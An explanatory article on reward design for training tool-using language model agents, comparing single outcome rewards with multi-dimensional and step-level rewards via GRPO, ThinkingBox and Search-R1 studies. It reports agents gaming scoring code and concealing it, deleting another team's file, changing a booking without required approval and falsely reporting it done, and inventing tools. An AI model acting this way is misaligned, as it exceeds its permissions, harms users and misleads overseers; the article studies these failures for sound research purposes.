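# Multi-dimensional rewards and single outcome rewards for training language model agents

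## Rewards for language model agents and two ways to divide them

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search engines, databases or booking systems. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training method changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can base the reward only on the final result, such as whether the code passed its tests or the user clicked, or add separate scores for qualities such as following instructions, agreeing with the data that the tools returned, or staying relevant to the request. Separate scores give the developer more control over what the agent learns, but each one can rise without the quality it is meant to measure improving.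 Dividing the reward may therefore make an agent more reliable, or it may only replace some errors with others that none of the scores measure.

### From an attempt to an update

The policy is the model under training, treated as a rule for choosing what to write or do next. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by the policy, consisting of its reasoning, its tool calls, the replies it received and the final answer. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an agent's state as all the text produced and received so far, and an action as the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. When the agent finishes a step, a tool's output or a user's message is added to the text. The policy does not control these additions, so two rollouts that begin alike can end very differently.

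Training uses scores to update the model through the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than the others it is compared with. The method raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, in proportion to the advantage's size. The update doesn't distinguish tokens that helped the score from those that didn't, so if a rollout scores well despite an invented fact, that fact becomes more probable along with everything else in the rollout.

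For mathematics and code, a short program can produce the score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of the same name, describes programs that compare the model's final answer with the known one, or compile the model's code and run it against test cases. These scores and a user's click are both outcome rewards, which are based only on the final result.

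No such program can check whether an answer is helpful, so developers use a reward model, which is trained to produce the scores used in training another model. To build one, DeepSeek prompted an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers to the same question. It ran each comparison four times, shuffling the order of the answers to offset any position bias, then averaged the results and kept only the pairs with a clear gap between the two answers. The remaining 66,000 pairs became the training data. DeepSeek-V3 acted as a judge, which is a language model prompted to score an answer, with or without special training for the task. Judges often use a rubric, a list of written criteria, usually with weights. A rubric for a restaurant search might give three points if the opening hours match the database and one if the reply fits on a single line.

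### Dividing over time and dividing over qualities

A developer who finds one final score too coarse can divide it by step or by quality. A process reward scores each step on the way to the result. A multi-dimensional reward gives separate scores for qualities such as instruction following and factual consistency (agreement between what the agent says and what its tools or reference data returned). People confuse the two because both yield several numbers per rollout. A system can use either, both or neither, since a process reward can score a single quality at every step and a multi-dimensional reward can score several qualities once, at the end.

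| | One quality | Several qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Scored once, at the end | Did the user click? | Click, factual consistency and format of the final answer |
| Scored at every step | Was this search useful? | Usefulness and factual consistency of every search and message |

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues, 2017) describes the reward in multi-objective reinforcement learning as a vector with one component per objective. This divides the reward by quality, without implying anything about when it is given.

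Some systems do not fit neatly into the table. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write its reasoning as a graph of linked steps, then scores the finished graph on five measures, such as whether a path leads from the given facts to the answer. These scores assess the process, but they are given only once, at the end, so the reward is divided over qualities but not over steps. Conversely, a reward model can score every step without learning from step labels. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines two kinds of reward model, both of which score every step. The process-supervised kind learns from human labels on whether the steps so far are correct. The outcome-supervised kind learns only from whether the final answer was correct, so its score at each step estimates the chance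 of reaching a correct answer.

### Three answers about a restaurant

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for a vegetarian restaurant near the station that is open late on Sunday, and wants the reply as one line with the name, address and closing time. The developer's outcome reward is 1 if the user clicks on the restaurant and 0 otherwise. Three rollouts end as follows.

| Answer | Click (outcome) | Factual consistency | Instruction following |
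|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format, invented opening hours | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| True facts, four paragraphs long | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| True facts, correct format | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If answers are scored only by clicks, the one with invented hours ties for first and the sound one comes last, perhaps because that user read the address and put the phone away. The vector keeps the three scores separate, but the training method still needs a single number, or at least a rule for turning the three scores into one update.

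The method in most of the work on LLM agents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, scores each, and computes the advantage of rollout i as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the rollout's reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how well a rollout ought to score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the cost of that model. In training its first reasoning model, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question. It also limited how far one update could move the policy and penalised drift from a reference copy.

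We can add a fourth rollout to the restaurant example, which recommends a place the database lists as closed, uses the wrong format, and gets no click. The click rewards are then 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The standard deviation depends on whether we divide the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 or G, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for GRPO in general. Dividing by G − 1 gives 0.577 and advantages of ±0.866, while dividing by G gives 0.5 and advantages of ±1. The figures below use G − 1. Under both conventions, the rollout with invented opening hours gets a positive advantage, and the one with the sound answer gets a negative advantage of the same size. With a single reward at the end, every token the policy wrote in a rollout receives the same advantage, including both the made-up closing time and the sensible search before it.

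After division by the standard deviation, a single success among four rollouts has an advantage of 1.5, while each of two successes has an advantage of 0.866. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that this division gives larger advantages to questions with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers. If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal about what to prefer.

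### Three ways to combine the scores

A hybrid reward combines several scores into one training signal. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, with weights that the developer chooses. DeepSeek's first reasoning model was trained on an equally weighted sum of a reward for accuracy and a reward for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Liu and colleagues also combine their five graph measures in a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1.

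A gate is a pass-or-fail check that sets all or part of the reward to zero when failed. The remaining option is to count one reward only if another is earned, which is a gate on part of the reward. For example, the click might count only when the facts are correct. Here is the reward each rule gives the four restaurant rollouts, with the advantage in brackets.

| Rollout | Click only | Plain sum | Sum, gated on facts | Click counts only if facts hold |
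|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hours | 1 (+0.87) | 2 (+0.50) | 0 (−0.87) | 1 (−0.26) |
| Four paragraphs | 1 (+0.87) | 2 (+0.50) | 2 (+0.87) | 2 (+0.78) |
| Sound, no click | 0 (−0.87) | 2 (+0.50) | 2 (+0.87) | 2 (+0.78) |
| Closed restaurant | 0 (−0.87) | 0 (−1.50) | 0 (−0.87) | 0 (−1.31) |

The plain sum gives the sound answer credit but ties it with the other two, because a total doesn't show which qualities earned the points. An invented closing time is penalized no more than a long reply. Doubling the weight on facts would separate the invented answer from the other two (totals of 2, 3, 3 and 0), but the data don't show that 2 is the right weight. The gate does punish the invention, but it scores that answer the same as the closed restaurant, discarding the credit for correct format. Early in training, when most rollouts may fail the check, whole groups can score zero and provide no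 learning signal. Rewarding the click conditionally keeps some of the credit that the gate discards.

Liu and colleagues apply the conditional idea to the advantage itself. If r̄ is the share of correct answers in the group, a correct rollout's advantage starts at 1 − r̄ and rises if its other scores beat the average among correct rollouts, with no penalty if they fall short. A wrong rollout's advantage starts at −r̄, and its other scores can only lower it. The quality of the reasoning therefore can't make the advantage positive for a wrong answer or negative for a correct one.

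### Arguments for dividing

A single score works less well for agents than for short question answering. Oh and colleagues note that a rollout may span hundreds of actions, and that one number at the end gives little guidance about which of them mattered. A booking might fail because of a bad search at step 3 or a mistyped date at step 90. On hard tasks nearly every rollout fails, so the rewards in a group are all zero and GRPO has nothing to compare. Scores for partial progress would at least distinguish between the failed rollouts.

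The other argument is that the outcome leaves some qualities untested, and the best early evidence for it comes from mathematics. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. They measured the share of final answers that were wrong and the trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. Without reward models, training on final answers alone gave 23.5% wrong answers and a trace error of 19.8%. Training on worked human solutions gave 22.3% and 11.4%. The two models were about equally accurate, but the one trained on final answers more often reached right answers by bad reasoning. The size of that gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. If both had to object to a solution, the trace errors were 7.9% and 4.8%, and if one objection was enough, they were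 31.7% and 18.0%.

In the same experiments, reinforcement learning against an outcome-supervised reward model, trained without step labels, reduced trace error to 5.5%, close to the 3.8% of the best process-based method. The reward model's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on. The authors say this may be specific to the dataset. Still, the result means that bad reasoning behind right answers does not by itself prove that step labels are necessary.

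DeepSeek's first reasoning model mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and checking the final answer did not penalise this. For the successor, DeepSeek added a second reward, equal to the proportion of words in the target language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency fell during training without this reward and stayed steady with it. Adding the reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward because readers prefer consistent language.

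### Arguments against

Every added score needs a grader, and a policy can learn to satisfy the grader instead of the user. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to stand for. DeepSeek saw it with the helpfulness model described above. During training, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, and did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies can also exploit systematic flaws in process reward models, which grade individual steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such models bring back, at the step level, the weakness that checkable outcomes had removed. Reward hacking also occurs with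 rubrics.

Collecting step labels also takes a lot of human work. For their process-supervised model of school arithmetic, Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, after discarding about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or the problems were ambiguous. In mathematics, researchers can avoid human labels by restarting from a given step many times and counting how often the final answer is correct. Oh and colleagues explain that this fails for agents because actions such as sending an email or deleting a file can't be undone to try the step again.

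Two recent proposals aim to provide step-level information without human labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces a learned grader with programmed checks on each step, which are derived from the declared type of each operation. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier only to predict the final outcome, on the reasoning that a verifier that spots the faulty step will predict better. Both methods still require choosing weights when there are several qualities to balance.

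### When an added reward is safe

One classical result says exactly when an extra reward cannot corrupt the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered a learner that moves between states and collects rewards. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and let γ be the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks later rewards. Suppose each move from state s to state s′ earns, on top of the ordinary reward, the amount

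F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Then the policies that are best with the extra reward are exactly those that were best without it. Any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy come out best unless one assumes more about the task.

The reason is that the intermediate potentials cancel. When the discounted extras are summed along a rollout from s₀ to s_T, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that in tasks that end, the guarantee requires every end state to have potential zero. The sum is then −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every rollout from the same start. If GRPO receives only the total for each rollout, subtracting the group's mean removes the extra completely, so a potential-based reward can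 help only where the method credits steps separately.

Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows what happens when extra rewards don't cancel out. A simulated bicycle loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at the goal. If it also gets 3 points for each move toward the goal and no penalty for moving away, it can score more by riding in circles than by arriving. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported this behaviour in a simulated cyclist, which circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential-based reward prevents this by subtracting as many points for moving away as it adds for moving closer, so a full circle adds nothing. An agent that gets a small bonus for every search has a similar incentive to keep searching instead of finishing the task.

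*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the theorem to progress scores produced by a language model. When the scores are used as a potential, they can be wrong at any state without changing which policy is best. In a three-state test problem, the best policy stayed the same under all four sets of potentials tried, including one that was deliberately misleading and ten to twenty times the size of the real reward. Bad scores can still slow learning, and the theorem does not determine how much.

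Most added rewards lack this form. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that the bonus rewards a language model wrote for their small grid-world agents lack it, and that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer attempts or delay finishing. Such rewards can still work very well without the guarantee this form provides. On a task that involved finding a key and opening a door, success rose from 2.3% without any added reward to 97.6% after the language model revised its bonuses using feedback from trial runs.

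Format scores, factual-consistency scores and rubric totals are not potential differences either, and developers usually don't want them to be. The theorem is useful when a developer trusts the original reward and wants to keep the same optimal policy. A developer adds a factual-consistency score to a reward for clicks because the policy that earns the most clicks may invent opening hours, and the developer wants a different policy to be optimal. Experiments are then needed to show whether the new optimal policy is an improvement.

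### How outcome rewards came to dominate

Step-level supervision developed in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues compared it with outcome supervision in 2022. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) then trained reward models on between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and found that step supervision beat outcome supervision at every amount of data. Also in 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues divided human feedback both ways, using separate reward models for different kinds of error and scoring individual passages of an answer. DeepSeek-R1 took a simpler approach in January 2025. Its forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition with only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. DeepSeek had tried process reward models early on and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a step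 in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and it concluded that a learned step grader would invite reward hacking and need repeated retraining. Many developers adopted this simpler approach and soon applied it to agents that use tools.

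## Tool-using agents rewarded only for the final result

Much office work ends with a change to a database, such as a moved booking, a refund or a new insurance claim. A program can check whether the records are right without judging anybody's wording, so this work suits a single outcome reward well. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) present ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system of simulated workplaces where an agent serves a simulated customer or employee. They trained agents with its pass-or-fail result as the only reward, and the best of them became more accurate and much more consistent. In two other studies, agents trained to use tools developed bad habits while their task scores rose.

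### How ThinkingBox decides on a pass

The benchmark has 507 tasks at five fictional organisations: a retailer, a hotel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of an online bank and a consultancy.

1. ThinkingBox resets the database to a fixed starting state and opens a separate session, so one attempt cannot affect another.
2. A language model playing the user sends an opening request. It keeps some facts back until the agent asks for them.
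3. The agent reads the company's policy, looks up records, talks to the user and changes records through its tools. It stops when it declares the task finished or reaches a limit.
4. A program compares the final database, field by field, with the one end state that the task's writers marked as correct. It looks for wrong values, missing changes and extra ones, such as a duplicate ticket or an edit to another customer's order.
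5. In 30 of the 507 tasks, a judge also checks the agent's last message for a required property, such as keeping confidential hotel information out of it.

Li and colleagues write the verdict as a product, V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m, where c_i is 1 if check i passes and 0 if it fails. The agent receives V as its reward only at the end. It may look things up in any order, ask extra questions or recover from a failed call, as long as the final records are right.

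A single pass or fail can thus depend on many conditions, and failing any one of them loses the whole reward. *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes a traveller who has booked a suite for $1,450 and wants a deluxe room instead. The hotel company requires a manager's approval for this change. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the support ticket as solved and told the traveller the change was done.

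Suppose this task had four checks: the booking is unchanged, nobody has issued a refund, an approval request exists, and the ticket is still open.

| Attempt | Checks passed | Average of the checks | All checks required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the room, refunds, closes the ticket | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Requests approval but closes the ticket | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
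| Requests approval and leaves the ticket open | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 |

Partial credit would give an agent that does nothing a score of 0.75, because most database errors come from taking actions. Multiplying the results of the checks removes this incentive to do nothing. But it also means that the third attempt, which needs one small correction, earns no more than the first.

### What the training achieved

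Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, using GRPO on V alone. The training pool held 187 tasks, none of them in the benchmark, and each group consisted of eight attempts at one task. GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal, so the researchers selected tasks of suitable difficulty. They ran the untrained model n times on each candidate task, counted k successes, and modelled the true success rate as Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½). They then sorted the tasks into difficulty bands and kept the three with success rates between 8% and 90%. Even at 8%, a group of eight contains no success about half the time (0.92⁸ ≈ 0.51). During training, they also replaced any group whose rewards were all equal.

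The best version of the model came after 50 training steps. The table gives its average success over 20 attempts per task.

| Workplace | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 64.03% | 67.91% |
| Car insurance | 47.85% | 56.45% |
| Hotel booking | 53.41% | 62.69% |
| Bank IT support | 47.88% | 62.40% |
| Consultancy support | 45.69% | 54.51% |
| All 507 tasks | 51.70% | 60.78% |

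The overall gain is about 920 more successes in 10,140 attempts. This put the model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 58.31%, but the lead is small given standard errors of roughly two points on each figure. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 66.50%.

Consistency improved more. Jaloza reports that the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, and that in the hotel task the trained model left the booking and payments untouched every time. The paper reports a score of 10.93% for the untrained model on its own measure of 20 successes in a row. This is 55.4 of 507 tasks, so it cannot be a plain count of tasks like Jaloza's 38.

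Before this training, the model had already solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, so much of the improvement probably came from making occasional successes regular. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model with fewer successes to build on, gained less evenly. The team trained it by updating only a small set of added weights, and it went from 19.90% to 41.89% in retail but only from 2.33% to 3.37% in the consultancy. The trained 27B model still failed 400 of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 attempts.

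These are good results for a reward of one bit per rollout. But all three of the team's training runs used the same verdict, and none gave credit for separate checks, so the results don't show that one bit is better than several.

### Right records, wrong message

In 477 of the 507 tasks, nothing checks what the agent tells the user. An earlier Microsoft test detected an agent that told a traveller it had added a quiet-room request when the field in the booking was still empty. But an agent that makes the correct change and then describes it wrongly still passes. When used as a training reward, such a check does not penalize a false closing message, so factual consistency towards the user depends on the habits the model already had.

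Li and colleagues accept this gap to keep a judge's errors out of the verdict. They break down errors only for failed attempts, so they don't report how often passing attempts contained false messages. Before training, 16.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's failures mainly involved an incomplete or contradictory reply or a missing confirmation, which suggests that communication was a weakness of this model. The check also misses reasoning that doesn't follow from the evidence, as long as the final records are correct.

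The verdict also depends on the simulated user. If that model invents an order number, the agent may fail even if it acted correctly. In an audit of 19,390 simulated user replies, two judge models flagged 6.33% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the 60 flagged replies they checked, so the true rate may well be lower. The audit covered benchmark runs, in which GPT-5.4-mini played the user. It gives no error rate for GPT-5 Chat, which played the user in training.

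### Inventing tools that do not exist

Every ThinkingBox task has a correct outcome that the agent can reach with the tools it has. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested agents on requests they could not fulfil with the tools they had. For each of 296 tools, for uses such as web search, transport and finance, they wrote two requests that the agent could answer only with that tool. In one test, the user asks for the tool by name, but the agent has no tools. In the other, the agent has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both is to admit that the necessary tool is missing. A judge model counted how often the agent instead invented a tool, often along with its output, or misused the irrelevant one.

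The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, following ReCall, a method that teaches a model to write out its reasoning and then call tools. They describe the wider family, which includes the search agent Search-R1, as centred on outcomes. The task reward on held-out problems doubled, but the rate at which the model invented or misused tools rose to 90.2% in the first test and 100% in the second.

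| Model | No tools | Irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to think, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, told not to use unlisted tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

A developer who ran only ordinary tests would have missed the change and concluded that the agent had improved. The trained model's score on a standard test of tool calls over several turns rose from 13.6% to 23.5%, and its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than three points.

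It is unclear how much of this increase the outcome reward caused. The runs in the second and third rows of the table used the same data, reward and optimiser, and differed only in whether the model had to write a thinking step before acting. Errors rose far more with that step. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase accompanies reasoning more than reinforcement learning as such. Other comparisons fit this conclusion. Turning on Qwen3-8B's optional thinking mode, without any further training, raised the error rate from 36.2% to 56.8% in the irrelevant-tool test, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when no tools were available. Training on school mathematics without tools also raised the error rates.

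One weakness of comparing the two training runs is that the model without the thinking step learned less overall, gaining only 0.06 in task reward while the other gained 0.23. A fairer comparison would use checkpoints at which the two models had reached the same task reward.

None of these runs varies the reward either. Testing whether the reward is the cause would mean keeping the thinking step and changing the reward, for instance by deducting points for calls to tools that aren't on the list. A separate run would be needed to test the effect of adding training tasks that no available tool can solve and giving the agent full marks for admitting it. That run would still use a single outcome reward, so if it fixed the problem, the fault would lie in the choice of training tasks, and there would be no need to divide the reward.

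The experiment in the last row of the table comes closest to adding a second objective. The researchers trained the model further on pairs of answers, teaching it to admit when the tool was missing and to call the tool correctly, rather than evasively refuse, when it was available. Errors fell substantially but stayed above their original level, and the model lost about half of its gain in task reward.

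Fixes of this kind can also shift errors to situations that the developer didn't test. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested five published remedies for wrong tool calls on two small models. With the tool descriptions used for tuning, errors fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points. The researchers then tried five altered set-ups, with changes such as renaming the correct tool, rewriting its description or adding similar-looking tools. Errors rose by a total of 13.5 points across these, or 2.7 per set-up. No remedy had a lower error rate than the untreated model across all six set-ups. The finding doesn't directly concern rewards, because these remedies work through extra training data or by altering the model's internal activity. But it means that a drop in invented tools on one fixed list of tools is weak evidence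 of a more reliable agent.

### Calling tools without needing them

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder fault, in which an agent calls a tool for something it could have done itself. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. During reinforcement learning, tool-call turns per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8 on held-out competition problems.

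Hard problems may require more calls, so a higher count is not always wasteful. For comparison, the researchers sampled many attempts from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and recorded the largest number of calls in any correct attempt at each problem. The trained models exceeded the average of these maximums. However, the maximums come from the weaker model, and problems that only the stronger one can solve may take more steps.

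A short calculation shows why an outcome reward would encourage the habit. Let p be the chance of a right answer without the tool and q the chance with it. If only correctness counts and calls are free, calling the tool pays whenever q is greater than p, by however little. Zeng and colleagues therefore put a price on calls. A wrong answer still earned −1, but a right answer with n calls earned

R = 1 − 0.05n

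with n capped at 16. A right answer could never earn less than 0.2, so even a wasteful solution beat a wrong one. Under this rule, a single call pays only if 0.95q − (1 − q) exceeds p − (1 − p), which means that q must be more than about 1.026 times p. An agent that is right 90% of the time unaided should call the tool only if that lifts its chance above 92.3%.

The penalty applies only to right answers, so it works like the conditional rewards in the restaurant example. But even a small penalty can have a large effect once GRPO normalizes the rewards. Suppose a group has four correct rollouts, two that made one call and two that made two calls. Their rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, and after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are ±0.87. Two right and two wrong answers under a plain reward of 1 or 0 give the same advantages. If all-correct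 groups like this one stay in the training data, saving one call on an easy problem is reinforced as strongly as getting a difficult one right.

The researchers applied the new reward to models already trained with outcome-only rewards. In tests on three sets of problems, the 7B model's average number of tool-call turns fell from 5.1 to 1.7.

| Test, 7B model | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, with price on calls | Turns, outcome only | Turns, with price on calls |
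|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 92.34% | 92.44% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Competition, 2024 (AIME) | 40.00% | 35.83% | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Competition, 2025 (AIME) | 23.33% | 24.17% | 8.6 | 2.5 |

Average accuracy dropped by 1.1 points, entirely because of the 2024 competition. The model answered each of that competition's 30 problems eight times, so the difference is 10 answers out of 240, too few to tell a real loss from chance. The 32B model made about three fifths fewer tool calls and became slightly more accurate on average. On this evidence, the added reward term reduced tool calls with little or no loss of accuracy, and the benefit was clearest on easy arithmetic.

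This study comes closer than *The Reasoning Trap* to isolating the effect of the reward, because it compares two rewards in continued training. It shows that penalizing calls reduces them, which would be true whatever had caused the increase. A test of whether the outcome reward was the cause would start both versions from the model trained only on worked examples, and use the same problems, group size and number of steps. A further run with a reward unrelated to correctness would show whether calls increase under any prolonged training. The researchers found a second cause. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it nearly always solved without tools, which they attributed to models misjudging what they know. Training another model, ReTool-32B, to prefer solutions with few calls reduced its tool use by 82.8%, without any change to an outcome reward.

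Zeng and colleagues also report that access to tools made most models less accurate on easy arithmetic. The size of that effect is doubtful because the way they chose the easy problems favours the tool-free condition. They counted a problem as easy for a model if at least half of the model's answers without tools were right, then compared those same tool-free scores with its scores with tools.

### Passing the check by cheating

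Unneeded tool calls waste money but leave the final answer correct. An agent can also earn its reward with a worthless result, by tampering with the check or by breaking a rule that the check doesn't cover. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the task. When asked, the models acknowledged that users didn't want this. The problem persisted a year later, when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most would not admit it afterwards.

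The testing company Gray Swan published newer figures on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, another Google model. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

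A check that measured only free space would pass that agent, but a comparison like ThinkingBox's would fail it if the records compared included the other team's file. Tampering is easier to prevent than the omission of a relevant record from the comparison. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the ThinkingBox environment prevents the agent from accessing the grading code, the credentials and the user's private information. It also reports technical breakdowns separately, so that an outage doesn't count as a failed task.

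Outcome training doesn't always teach models to cheat, even where loopholes exist. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, built to study how cheating emerges. EleutherAI found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning, and suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to apply exploits learned on one problem to others.

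Gray Swan tested finished models that differ in size, data and every stage of training, so we can't use its figures to work out how much of the cheating any particular reward caused. To make that measurable, a developer has to disclose the reward and let others change it. Microsoft has released the ThinkingBox environment, benchmark and training code, and Li and colleagues have published the reward formula, the size of the training pool and the main settings. Their system already computes each check separately before multiplying the results. Another team could therefore train the same model on the average of the checks, or on the product plus a score for truthful messages, and count how many of the 507 tasks it then passes in all 20 attempts.

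## Search agents rewarded for format and retrieval as well as the answer

A search agent answers questions by looking things up, and a developer can score it by comparing its answer with a known one. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained agents on this score alone. Two months later, a team with some of the same members added rewards for correct format and for finding useful text. The format reward often helped, but the retrieval reward mostly didn't. Other researchers have since had better results from scoring individual searches. The results seem to depend on what the added score measures and which part of the rollout gets the credit.

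### How Search-R1 works

The prompt tells the model to reason between one pair of tags, write any search query between a second, and give its final answer between a third. When the model closes a query, the system pauses generation, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and inserts the top three passages. The model then reasons again and either searches or answers, with a limit of four actions. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference string exactly and 0 otherwise.

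One test question asks for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model trained without search guesses Beyoncé and answers Houston. Search-R1 looks up the perfume, finds Britney Spears, and looks up her birthplace, McComb. It then runs a third search on where McComb is, which the paper interprets as the model checking itself, and answers "McComb, Mississippi". That answer would earn a reward of 1 even without the third search, but "McComb" alone would earn 0.

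The training update skips the retrieved passages, since the model didn't write them. Including them lowered a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model's average exact match over seven question sets from 0.431 to 0.343. A model given one fixed round of retrieved passages scored 0.304, and one trained by reinforcement learning without search scored 0.276.

### Adding points for format and retrieval

If the model garbles the tags around a query, no search takes place. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a format reward with weight λf. A program checks that the tags pair up, come in the right order and have no stray text between them, but an agent can pass this check without ever searching.

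They then added a retrieval reward, with weight λr, for rollouts that give a wrong answer but retrieve text containing the reference answer. The full reward r has five cases. The last column uses one of the stronger settings they tried on the 7B model.

| Final answer | Format | Reference answer in retrieved text | r | λf = 0.2, λr = 0.1 | λf = 0.4, λr = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Yes or no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
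| Right | Faulty | Yes or no | 1 − λf | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Correct | Yes | λf + λr | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | Correct | No | λf | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | Faulty | Not checked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the smaller weights, every right answer receives a higher reward than every wrong one. With the larger weights, a wrong answer in the correct format can receive 0.7, while a right answer in a faulty format receives 0.6. This reversal happens whenever 2λf + λr exceeds 1.

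The retrieval reward is added to the total for the whole rollout and doesn't specifically credit the search that found the text, although the authors call it "intermediate". It mainly separates failed rollouts from one another. Suppose all five rollouts in a GRPO group are wrong but correctly formatted, and two of them retrieved the answer. As with the small penalty on tool calls, GRPO's normalization then reinforces those two as strongly as it would two correct rollouts in a group with three wrong ones, however small λr is.

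### Effects on accuracy

The team trained base models, which have only learned to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, which have also learned to follow requests. They tested the retrieval reward only on 3B and 7B base models. The table gives average exact match over the seven question sets.

| Model | Training method | Answer only | Answer and format | Answer, format and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
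| 3B base | PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B base | GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | PPO | 0.325 | 0.334 | – |
| 3B instruction-tuned | GRPO | 0.336 | 0.319 | – |
| 7B base | PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B base | GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.410 |
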